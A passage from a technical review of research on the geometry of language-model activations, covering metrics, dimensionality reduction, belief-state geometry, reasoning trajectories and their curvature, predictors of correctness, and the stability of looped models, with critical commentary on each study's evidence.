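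*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) corrects for both. Its matrix H is the covariance of the rows of W, with each token weighted by its current probability. In the two-token example, the step along x now has length zero. The step along y has squared length 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either token. This equals 1 when the model is undecided and about 0.04 when it is 99% sure. To use H at an earlier layer, the method multiplies it on both sides by the Jacobian J of the layers in between. Half the squared length then approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the model's predicted distribution has changed.

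Wang and colleagues computed this metric exactly at four layers of GPT-2 Small. At those layers, it was more than 97% away from any metric that treats all directions alike, and its weight was concentrated in the equivalent of 2% to 17% of the dimensions. Most of what Euclidean distance measures therefore has little effect on the next token. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) makes the same point in theory, that activations close together in Euclidean distance can have very different effects, and activations far apart can have similar ones. But the metric holds only for small differences between activations, and it covers only the next token, while an activation may also hold information that the model uses several tokens later.

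### Reducing many dimensions to a few

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. A plot of the first two components preserves as much of the variance as any two-dimensional projection can. In the example with variances 100 and 1, the first component accounts for 99% of the variance, but a plot of it would not show the answer if the answer depends on the other axis. PCA can also produce smooth curves from random data, so a neat arc is weak evidence of real structure in the activations.

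Two other methods, t-SNE and UMAP, arrange points on the page so that close neighbours stay close, rather than preserving variance. They are good at revealing unlabelled groups. But the sizes of the groups and the gaps between them mean little, and a different setting can produce a very different plot. Two separate groups on such a plot are a reason to test whether they are also separate in the original space.

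Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position within the cloud. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although PCA needs two components to draw it. The TwoNN estimator, which Lv and colleagues used, takes the distances r₁ and r₂ from each of n points to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours and computes

dimension = n / Σ ln(r₂ / r₁)

In a high-dimensional cloud, a point's second-nearest neighbour is barely farther away than its nearest, because there is so much room just beyond the nearest one. The ratios of the two distances are therefore close to 1, and the estimated dimension is large. If the logarithms of the ratios average 0.1, the estimate is 10 dimensions. Lv and colleagues found that fewer than 128 principal components, about 3% of the total, explained most of the variance in activations during written reasoning. The TwoNN estimates were also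 far below the full dimension. So something constrains the activations, but it could be grammar or topic rather than reasoning.

To compare two layers, or two models whose activations have different lengths, researchers use centred kernel alignment (CKA). They run the same inputs through both, put the centred activations into the rows of two matrices X and Y, and compute

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

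where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is 1 if one set is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. In effect, it asks whether inputs that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other. Directions with high variance dominate the result. If X has two uncorrelated axes with variances 100 and 1, and Y keeps only the larger axis, CKA is 0.99995, even though Y has lost the other axis completely. If Y keeps only the smaller axis, CKA is 0.01. A high score therefore doesn't show that two layers contain the same information, and no score shows what the information is.

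### A shape predicted in advance

The methods so far describe whatever shape appears in the activations, and people easily read meaning into shapes. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) instead predicted a shape from theory and then looked for it.

They trained small transformers on tokens from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Their main example, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

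An observer who knows these rules but sees only the tokens can maintain a belief state, which consists of one probability for each hidden state. With the belief written as a row vector η, the update on seeing token x is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)·1)

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T(x) is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). An A changes it to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and a B after that changes it to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The order B, A gives (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so the belief depends on the order of the tokens as well as their counts.

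Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, called a simplex. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for complete ignorance. Seeing a token moves every possible belief, mapping the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside it. With three possible tokens at every step, the copies contain smaller copies, and the reachable beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues could calculate this pattern without looking at any activations.

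Their transformer had four layers and 64 numbers per activation. It learned only to predict the next token and never saw the hidden states. The researchers ran every possible input through it, recorded each final-layer activation a, and used linear regression to find the matrix M and vector c that best predict the true belief b:

b ≈ Ma + c

Plotting the predictions reproduced the fractal, including its fine structure.

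A regression on 64 numbers can fit many patterns, so it might have produced the fractal from any set of activations. To test this, Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs, which keeps the fractal but breaks its link to the inputs. The regression then placed every activation at the centre of the triangle. With the original beliefs, a regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually over training.

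A second process tests whether the model stores only its next-token prediction. The process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can be in 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token but differ about later ones. The transformer represented these states differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between true beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. A metric based on the next token would place some of these states close together, although the model needs the difference between them to predict later tokens. The whole shape appeared only when the researchers joined the activations from all layers end to end, so a search for the best single layer would have missed it.

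The experiment shows that the beliefs can be read out linearly, but not how the model computes them. In a follow-up, *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on toy processes whose tokens were built from five independent hidden parts. Tracking every combination of the parts would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each part separately takes 10. The trained models used about 10, even when they had room for all 242, and represented each part in its own set of directions at right angles to those of the other parts.

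### Belief states in language models

Researchers can't write down the hidden states behind ordinary English, so they have looked for belief states in language models indirectly. Sarfati and colleagues drew lists of numbers from a normal distribution and gave them to the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 without extra training. After about 100 numbers, the model's next-number probabilities closely matched the true distribution. At layer 14, activations for lists with different means lay along one smooth curve, and those for lists with different spreads lay along another. A linear probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 still worked on nearby pairs, but became less accurate farther along the curve. A single direction therefore can't represent the mean over the whole range, which is a problem for steering discussed in later sections.

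Good predictions don't prove that a model tracks beliefs. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 pretrained models on sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. The pretrained models' predictions approached the best possible as the sequences grew longer, but no single algorithm matched the models in every setting. The researchers also trained a one-layer transformer on one three-state process. It used a weighted summary of the last few tokens, with learned weights that almost exactly matched the best ones for that method. In the pretrained models, the researchers could decode information from early layers that later layers bypassed.

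*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) added a known hidden state to more realistic text. While Gemma 2 wrote, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were assigned places on a ring, and at each token the active direction either stayed the same, with probability 0.95, or moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on about 102 million tokens of this text. A linear regression on the new model's activations recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. But the R² was already 0.41 for a control model trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising which direction is active, and only the remaining 0.08 reflects knowledge of the ring.

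Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each of the eight states and plotted the averages with PCA. They formed a ring in the right order. However, the activations may still have carried information about the previous state for a few tokens after each switch. Because the previous state was always a neighbour, that alone would pull neighbouring averages together. Jerpelea therefore repeated the analysis using only the text before the first switch, where there is no previous state. The ring disappeared from the PCA plot, but a direct search for a plane in which the averages follow a circle still found one. That plane explained 38% of the variance in the averages, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control models, the true order did not fit best.

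*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on ordinary text, for simplices that encode mixtures of beliefs. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a small number of active features. He grouped features that write to similar directions, fitted a simplex to each group and kept 13 candidates. If a group encodes a mixture of beliefs, an activation's position within the simplex should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five candidates passed this test on at least one of two sets of examples. In the results table, none of three randomly assembled groups passed, although the caption reports that one did. Only one of the five candidates also responded well to steering. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and they are much weaker evidence than the Mess3 result because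 there are no known hidden states to compare them against.

### Reasoning operations

Jeong and colleagues set out to map kinds of reasoning instead of beliefs. They used GPT-5 to label passages from written solutions to mathematics and theorem problems with one of eight operations, including breaking a problem down, deduction and algebra. Its labels matched the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled passages. They studied two Qwen models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

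For each layer, they scaled the activations to unit length, then reduced them to 128 dimensions with PCA and then to seven with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. An operation's direction in that space runs from the average of the passages without the operation to the average of the passages with it. A new passage's score is how far it lies along that direction. They evaluated the scores with AUROC, the probability that a passage with the operation scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

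Some words and positions give the operation away. "Therefore" suggests a conclusion, and final answers come last. The researchers therefore trained classifiers on word counts alone and on position alone:

| AUROC, averaged over operations | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 31B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position in the solution | 0.718 | 0.751 |
| Words only | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| Activations, averaged over the passage | 0.937 | 0.899 |

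Qwen3-8B's activations remained predictive (0.919) in passages containing words typical of a different operation. The model's result hardly changed without the discriminant analysis (0.938). Tokens shared by two operations were mixed together in the early layers and separated in the middle layers.

In another test, Jeong and colleagues prevented the first token of a passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it. The token's activation then moved less far in the direction for its operation, which shows that the signal depends on context. The test doesn't show that the model uses the direction to choose or carry out the operation.

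Word counts are also a weak baseline, because they ignore word order and meaning. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so the text contains everything that defines an operation here, and any model that processes text well would probably represent it. The method can't detect an operation that doesn't appear in the model's output. It also does little to separate good reasoning from bad. Within solutions that reached a wrong answer, the AUROC was 0.955 for passages with factual errors and 0.971 for comparable passages without them.

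### Learned curved coordinates

Lv and colleagues wanted coordinates that do reflect the quality of reasoning. They argue that straight-line distance between raw activations can reflect the scale of a particular layer more than the reasoning, so they trained a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an activation into a short code z, and its decoders reconstruct the activation from z. The metric at z is

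G(z) = the average of JᵀJ over the decoders

where J is a decoder's Jacobian. A small step in the code is long if it changes the reconstructed activation a lot. To measure a longer distance, the researchers connect each code to its nearest neighbours and find the shortest route through the network, which follows the curved surface instead of cutting across it.

They divided this route's length by the straight-line distance between the codes and found that low-quality reasoning can have lower ratios, which they interpret as a more direct path. But the route is measured in changes to the activation and the straight line in changes to the code, so a low ratio can also mean that the decoders stretch that region less. UMAP plots also showed high- and low-quality reasoning in different areas, but the low-quality examples contained deliberately planted errors, so the separation may reflect differences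 in the text.

GeoFaith, the scoring method that came out of this work, takes the last activation of a finished solution and measures the decoders' uncertainty in reconstructing it, on the assumption that good solutions end in familiar regions. It then adds a penalty for irregular changes in the model's confidence during the solution. It doesn't use the curved distances. On a test of whether mathematical steps are correct, GeoFaith reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 across three models, compared with 0.80 to 0.87 for a linear probe. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, its AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.60.

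Lv and colleagues also used the score as an extra reward in reinforcement learning. Compared with rewarding only correct answers, this raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 46.9% to 51.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, and from 69.6% to 73.9% for a four-billion-parameter one. Using only the decoder-uncertainty part of the score gave 45.2% and 70.1%, so the learned coordinates had little or no benefit by themselves.

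## Measuring movement across layers and reasoning steps

When activations are ordered by layer or reasoning step, researchers can measure how far they move at each step and how sharply their path turns. Several groups have used these measurements to judge whether reasoning is sound. The studies below use written text because it has clear steps and answers that researchers can check. Further tests are needed to show whether the findings also hold for continuous thoughts and loops.

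### Steps, lengths and turns

A displacement is the difference between one point on a path and the next. For the path (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 4), the displacements are (3, 0) and (0, 4). The other common measures are calculated from displacements.

| Measure | How to compute it | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Length of each displacement | 3, then 4 |
| Acceleration | Second displacement minus the first | (−3, 4), with length 5 |
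| Arc length | Sum of the lengths | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Net distance | Straight line from start to end | 5 |
| Straightness | Net distance divided by arc length | 5/7, about 0.71 |
| Cosine between steps | Dot product of the two displacements divided by the product of their lengths | 0 |
| Turning angle | Angle with that cosine | 90° |

Velocity is displacement per unit of time. Each layer, token or reasoning step normally counts as one unit, so the velocity equals the displacement. Some papers use "velocity" to mean only the length of the displacement. Their acceleration is then also a single number, so if the length goes from 3 to 4, the acceleration is 4 − 3 = 1.

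The cosine between successive steps is 1 if the path continues straight, 0 if it turns at a right angle and −1 if it doubles back. Some papers call this cosine "curvature", even though it is higher for straighter paths. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) defines directional curvature this way and incorrectly states that higher values mean more abrupt turns.

Curvature in the geometric sense is the amount of turning per unit of distance. Menger curvature takes the circle through three successive points and divides 1 by its radius. The circle through the three points above has a radius of 2.5, so the curvature is 0.4. Other formulas give other values for the same points. Jiang and colleagues use

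κ = √(‖v‖²‖a‖² − (v·a)²) / ‖v‖³

where v is the velocity and a the acceleration, and get 12/27, or about 0.44. Damirchi and colleagues have another measure, ‖a‖/‖v‖², which gives 5/16, or about 0.31, if v is the later step. It isn't even zero on a straight path if the speed changes. For the points 0, 1 and 3 on a line, it gives 0.25.

All three versions depend on the size of the path. If every coordinate doubles, the arc length doubles and the curvature halves, while straightness and turning angle stay the same. Jiang and colleagues' formula depends on scale, although they describe it as independent of scale. A model with larger activations can have lower curvature even if its paths have the same shape. Two random steps in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, so a turning angle near 90° means little without comparison to a null model.

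### Logical form, topic and language

*The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the logical form of an argument controls the velocity and curvature of its path, while subject matter controls the position. Two arguments have the same form if they differ only in what they are about. For example, "If it rains, the match is off; it is raining; so the match is off" has the same form as an argument about a virus and a network that has to shut down.

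To separate form from content, they had GPT-5 write 30 chains of deduction, each with 8 to 16 steps. GPT-5 then rewrote every chain for 20 topics and in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, which gave 2,430 texts in all. Six Qwen and Llama models with up to eight billion parameters read the texts. For each step, the researchers averaged the final-layer activations of its tokens, so that each text became a path with one point per step. They then measured how similar the paths were if two texts shared their logic, their topic or their language. For position and velocity they used the cosine, and for Menger curvature the correlation along the path. The results for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters are typical:

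| Average similarity | Same logic | Same topic | Same language | Same logic, steps shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Position depends mostly on language. Topic matters hardly more than logic, so the claim that subject matter controls position is only half right. Logic matters most for velocity and curvature, and the same ranking appeared in all six models. But the velocity similarity between texts with the same logic is only 0.17, which means they move in directions only slightly more alike than those of unrelated texts.

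The result for curvature is stronger, but matched texts share more than logic. Step 5 of one version is a rewrite of step 5 of another, so the two probably have similar lengths and connecting words, such as "if", "either" and "therefore". Either similarity could make the paths bend at the same places. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the steps before the model read them. This destroyed the similarity between the paths, and they conclude that the order of the reasoning is what matters. But shuffling also stops long steps from lining up with long steps and conclusions with conclusions, so this test can't rule out the simpler explanations. A stricter control would change the logic while keeping the lengths and connecting words the same.

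Zhou and colleagues also assume that the points are samples from a smooth curve, because velocity and curvature are strictly defined only for such a curve. They acknowledge that nobody can verify this for text, which comes in discrete pieces. Because the models only process finished arguments, they don't relate their measures to whether a model reasons correctly.

### Movement through the layers

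Damirchi and colleagues tested whether the path of the activations looks different when an answer is correct. They gave models a question together with one candidate answer and followed the path through the layers as well as along the text.

They began with simple measures: speed, its changes from layer to layer, the two versions of curvature described above, and arc length. Because they knew the right answers, they could search for any rule that separated right from wrong, such as right answers producing faster movement. On four sets of questions, speed worked best with Llama 3.1 8B and sometimes beat the model's own choice of answer. But no measure did so consistently, and the results were less consistent still with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Following only the answer's tokens, or only the last token, made the predictions worse. These results are poor for simple measures, because choosing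 a rule after seeing the answers should make it look better than it is.

Damirchi and colleagues concluded that lengths and angles discard too much, and trained a classifier on the displacements themselves. It is an LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. It reads the displacement at every layer for the first token, then at every layer for the second, and so on to the end of the answer. They trained it on one dataset at a time and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on a single activation, taken from the answer's last token in the middle layer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

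| Training dataset | Linear probe, average on the eight other datasets (%) | LSTM on displacements, same average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 70.5 | 79.3 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 50.6 | 53.0 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 69.6 |
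| CosmosQA (everyday stories) | 69.1 | 73.9 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 59.2 | 64.9 |

The LSTM beats the probe in every row, by 5.7 points on average. Most of that margin comes from two test sets, BoolQ and StoryCloze. StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, was used only for testing. The LSTM's average advantage is 23.7 points on StoryCloze and 19.7 on BoolQ, but only 0.8 across the other seven test sets. Of the 64 combinations of a training set with a different test set, the LSTM won 38. Some of its losses were large. After training on Social IQA, it scored 55.7% on CommonsenseQA, against 72.2% for the probe.

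One of the wins is also hard to believe, because the LSTM scored 96.9% on BoolQ after training on ARC-Challenge but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. It may have picked up on an accidental difference between right and wrong answers in the test data.

Even where the advantage is real, it may not come from movement, because the LSTM receives input from every token and every layer, while the probe receives one activation. When the researchers gave the same LSTM the activations instead of the displacements, it did better after training on ARC-Challenge (83.6% against 79.3%), about equally well after ARC-Easy (76.6% against 76.3%) and worse after OpenBookQA (69.9% against 76.8%). This is not surprising, because the two inputs contain nearly the same information. If a token's activation goes from h(0) to h(L), its displacements add up to h(L) − h(0), and the LSTM's memory lets it do that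 addition. Damirchi and colleagues argue that displacements remove the fixed traces of particular words, which should help with new data. That fits the OpenBookQA result but not the other two.

Their best evidence for movement is that a network given the same displacements as an unordered set scored 4 to 6 points lower on new datasets than the LSTM. The order of layers and tokens therefore seems to help, although the two networks also differ in design.

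### Where correct and incorrect solutions part

The candidate answers in that study came from the datasets, whereas *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) followed solutions that the models wrote. The researchers compared the base Llama 3.1 8B model with a version trained to follow instructions and a version trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They prompted the models to write numbered steps and recorded the activation just before each "Step" marker and the final-answer marker, so each solution gave a short path with one point per marker.

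They first trained linear probes to recognise each step's number. In the base and instruction-trained models, the probes became nearly perfect for every step up to the fifth, though later steps needed deeper layers. Step 1 is easy to recognise because the token before it is the end of the prompt. A probe trained on one version of the model usually recognised the same step in another version with over 90% accuracy at the best layer. Reasoning training therefore left the representation of the steps largely unchanged. Its clearest effect was on the point just before the answer, which probes could identify from the earliest layer with over 99% accuracy, compared with 80% in the instruction-trained model.

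Sun and colleagues interpret the regions as a sign of genuine progress in reasoning. To check that the wording alone doesn't explain the regions, they dropped the instruction to number the steps. Probes trained on the numbered solutions still reached 83% to 93% at their best layers, while probes trained on shuffled step numbers averaged 59%. However, a model could pass this test by tracking how many steps or how much text it has written, a kind of progress that doesn't require good reasoning.

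For correctness, they measured the distance between successive points in the final layer of the instruction-trained model on GSM8K:

| Movement | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

Correct and incorrect solutions start in the same way, but by the end the incorrect ones move about 12% less. A classifier trained on early steps had an average AUROC of 0.63 across layers (0.5 is chance), while one trained on late steps averaged 0.83 and reached 0.87 at its best layer. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that correctness shows in how the model reaches its final state as well as in the state itself.

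But the late-step features already include the final state, the activation just before the answer. That activation alone averaged 0.81, so adding the last movement raised the score by just 0.02. Even this small gain disappears when the researchers repeat the training with three random seeds and take the best layer each time:

| What the classifier sees | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Number of steps | 0.649 |
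| Features from vocabulary projection, such as the probability of the top token | 0.765 |
| Final state and last movement | 0.853 |
| Final state alone | 0.859 |

A linear probe on the final state alone predicts as well as the full path does. The final state contains information beyond the solution's length and the model's confidence in its next token. But by then the model has written its whole solution, so the prediction gives little early warning. Predictions from the first two or three steps would be much more useful, but they are only modestly better than chance.

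### Progress and stability as a score

Jiang and colleagues turned two measures of movement into a score for written reasoning. Progress is the net distance from the first token to the last, divided by the number of tokens T:

M = ‖z(T) − z(0)‖ / T

Stability means low average curvature, computed with the formula given earlier. The hypothesis is that sound reasoning makes steady progress without sharp turns, while faulty reasoning circles in one place.

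They measure M and curvature in an eight-dimensional space built from solutions marked as correct or incorrect. They convert each token's final-layer activation with the output-score metric described in the previous section and compute the displacements from token to token. They then compute the covariance of these displacements separately for correct and incorrect solutions, scale the two covariances to the same overall size, and subtract the incorrect one from the correct one. They keep the eight directions in which correct solutions vary most relative to incorrect ones. To classify a new solution, they fit a bell-shaped distribution to the values of M and curvature in each group and check which distribution the solution fits better.

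They tested the score on four models with four to eight billion parameters and six datasets, ranging from GSM8K to the morals of fables. It had the highest AUROC in 21 of the 24 combinations, ahead of measures of the model's confidence, probes on activations and two earlier path-based scores. In 11 of the 21, however, the lead was below 0.01. The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shows how the gains vary with the dataset:

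| Dataset | Best other method | Progress and stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.759 | 0.830 |
| Social IQA | 0.710 | 0.754 |
| TheoremQA (applying theorems) | 0.852 | 0.873 |
| GSM8K | 0.800 | 0.806 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.747 | 0.749 |
| Fables | 0.718 | 0.719 |

On mathematics, then, the path again adds next to nothing to a probe on activations.

The two signatures are also less independent than they look. The method picks directions in which correct solutions take relatively large steps, so they should travel farther there. Larger steps also mean lower curvature, even if the path has the same shape. When Jiang and colleagues left out the eight-dimensional space, the score kept most of its accuracy on the two datasets they report. Some of the signal must therefore exist before the fitting, but the fitting partly accounts for the neat contrast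 between straight correct paths and tangled incorrect ones.

Wrong solutions could also score badly merely because they are long. The net distance of a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps, so M falls by half when the walk becomes four times as long. None of the seven methods in the main comparison uses length alone, but the researchers did group solutions by length, which gives their best evidence against this explanation. Net distance grew roughly as T^0.82 for correct solutions and T^0.53 for incorrect ones, where a random walk would give T^0.5. The two groups therefore seem to differ even at the same length.

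Jiang and colleagues used vocabulary projection to sort tokens into three states by whether the model leaned towards words like "wait", "alternatively" or "therefore". Curvature rose most when the model went from exploring an alternative to rechecking its work, and incorrect solutions contained more of these shifts. A reader could notice much of this in the text. Detecting the same shifts when the model reasons without producing text would be more valuable, but the study doesn't cover that case.

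They also used the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Adding it to the usual rewards for correct answers and good format raised accuracy on GSM8K from 39.7% to 44.0% for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 67.8% to 71.2% for one with 1.5 billion. They call these experiments preliminary.

### Switching between modes

A path may be easier to describe in stretches than as a whole. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, assume that a model switches between a few modes while it writes, and that each mode has its own rule for getting from one sentence to the next:

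z(t+1) = A·z(t) + b + noise

Here z(t) is a compressed version of the activation at the end of sentence t. The researchers compress the activations with an encoder trained to place neighbouring sentences close together. The matrix A and the vector b depend on the current mode, and a table gives the probability of moving from each mode to each other mode. An algorithm uses the activations to estimate A and b for each mode, these probabilities, and which mode was active at each sentence. The researchers choose the number of modes with a criterion that penalises unnecessary ones.

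They compared four base models with versions trained for reasoning, using three mathematics datasets and one general-knowledge dataset. The table gives averages over the four datasets, with the base model first.

| Model | Effective number of modes | Chance of staying in the same mode | Distance from random switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
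| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 and QwQ, 32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

Despite the title, persistence rises clearly only in the Llama model and somewhat in the largest pair. Harrasse and colleagues put more weight on the last column, which measures how far the switching probabilities are from being the same for all modes. This measure rises in all four, which they interpret as a more differentiated structure.

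The most consistent finding, the distance from random switching, seems to add nothing to the other two columns. Suppose there are K modes, and the model stays in its current mode with probability p and is otherwise equally likely to switch to any other mode. The distance from random switching is then p − 1/K. With the effective number of modes as K, this formula gives 0.48, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.55 for the base models and 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.61 for the reasoning models, all within 0.02 of the reported values. The distance is therefore no evidence that the models follow particular routes from mode to mode.

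The modes pass several checks. Assigning them to the wrong sentences makes the next activation harder to predict. Shuffling the sentences makes the modes much shorter and removes their advantage over a single rule. The difference between base and reasoning models also remains if the researchers keep only problems that both solve, or train the encoder on sentences that aren't neighbours.

The checks don't settle whether training changed how the model computes or only the text it writes. Each model produced its own solutions, and models trained for reasoning write solutions with more checking and changes of plan. Running both models on the same text would help separate these two explanations.

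Harrasse and colleagues also tried using the modes to choose between partial solutions. They estimated which modes tend to end in wrong answers, let a model start four solutions, and stopped each at a quarter of its allowed length. They scored each start partly by how much time it had spent in those modes and continued only the one with the best score. They then added some new attempts before choosing an answer. Compared with self-consistency, which generates several solutions and takes the most common answer, this method raised accuracy in 11 of 12 tests, and by an average of 4.5 points across all 12. The variation between runs was often as large as the gain. Still, a score that works a quarter of the way through would be more useful than one that requires the finished solution. In another experiment, they shifted a base model's activations towards the reasoning model's typical transitions,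 and the base model then solved some problems it had consistently failed before.

### Which measures carry over to new data

The position of a step within a solution is the measure that has transferred best. Sun and colleagues trained probes on GSM8K that recognised step numbers in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and in MMLU with at least 85% accuracy at the best layer. These results come from one family of eight-billion-parameter models, and the probes identify how far a solution has progressed, not whether it is correct.

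Their predictor of correctness did much worse, with its AUROC falling from 0.87 on GSM8K to 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU. Even on GSM8K, it fell to 0.60 when the model could choose its own format. A monitor that depends on how the answer is laid out would be of little use in practice.

Zhou and colleagues found patterns of velocity and curvature that are stable across languages, topics and six models, but they used a single constructed dataset and did not link the patterns to accuracy. Damirchi and colleagues found that simple speed and curvature failed as general predictors. Their LSTM transfers better than a linear probe on average, but most of the gain comes from two test sets.

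The progress-and-stability score falls in between. Jiang and colleagues found that one version fitted to all six datasets still worked on most of them, though less well than versions fitted to each. A fitted score lost accuracy on a new kind of task until they shifted it to match that task's average values. Correct solutions to mathematics problems had similar, low curvature, while correct answers about social situations varied widely, so a curvature limit set for mathematics would reject some correct answers about social situations. Anyone using progress or curvature as a warning sign has to calibrate it for the task, and should first check whether a probe on the final activation works just as well.

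## Testing whether a reasoning path settles, cycles or spreads

Speed and curvature describe a path that a model has already taken. In a looped model, which applies the same rule at every step, researchers can also study where the path would lead if the loops continued. It may settle on one state, repeat a cycle, wander within a limited region or move ever farther away. Researchers can also disturb a state slightly and see whether the disturbance dies out or grows. The mathematics for this is well established, but it requires strict conditions that not every study of latent reasoning meets.

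### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

Suppose that the state is a single number s, and that every loop computes

s(t+1) = 0.48 · s(t) + 5.2

If s is 10, the loop returns 10, so 10 is a fixed point. Starting from 0, the loop gives 5.2, then 7.7, then 8.9. Each loop multiplies the error, meaning the distance from 10, by 0.48, so the error shrinks from 10 to 4.8, 2.3 and 1.1. After eight loops, about 0.3% of the original error is left.

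A real model holds thousands of numbers for each token, and its update rule isn't a straight line. Close to a fixed point, though, the Jacobian J approximates the rule well:

δ(t+1) ≈ J · δ(t)

where δ is the difference between the state and the fixed point. This approximation is called linearisation, and it turns the question into one about the eigenvalues of J. An eigenvector is a direction along which J only stretches, shrinks or flips a vector, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. Some eigenvalues are pairs of complex numbers. For these, J rotates δ within a plane and rescales it at the same time.

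| Eigenvalue | Effect of each loop on the error | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.48 | Shrinks it by about half | Settles |
| −0.48 | Shrinks it by about half and flips its sign | Settles, jumping from side to side |
| Size 0.9, rotation of 10° | Shrinks it by a tenth and turns it | Spirals inwards |
| Size 1, rotation of 10° | Turns it | Repeats a cycle of 36 states |
| 1.1 | Enlarges it by a tenth | Moves away |

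The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. If it is below 1, any small enough error eventually dies out, so the fixed point is an attractor, which is a state or set of states that nearby states converge to. A cycle can also be an attractor. An attractor's basin is the set of all starting states that lead to it.

An error can grow for a while before it dies out. Let J have the rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5). Its only eigenvalue is 0.5, but it turns the error (0, 1) into (4, 0.5), which is about four times as long, and it takes six loops for the error to become shorter than it started. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which J can lengthen an error in one loop. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that the norm can overestimate long-run growth in matrices like this one. The spectral radius can underestimate growth in the first few loops, which matter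 most in a model that runs only four.

Researchers seldom write out J in full. For a text of 100 tokens, Huginn's state has 528,000 numbers, so J would have about 279 billion entries. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* instead computes the effect of J on one direction at a time and estimates the largest eigenvalue from the results.

A Lyapunov exponent measures growth without needing a fixed point. It compares two paths that start very close together:

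λ = (1/t) · ln(gap after t steps / gap at the start)

for a tiny starting gap and a large t. In the one-number example, λ is ln 0.48, or about −0.73. A system with many dimensions has several exponents, and the largest one dominates after a random disturbance. If it is negative, neighbouring paths come together. If it is positive, they separate exponentially, and a tiny difference at the start soon leads to a very different state.

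### Three models that settle and one that drifts

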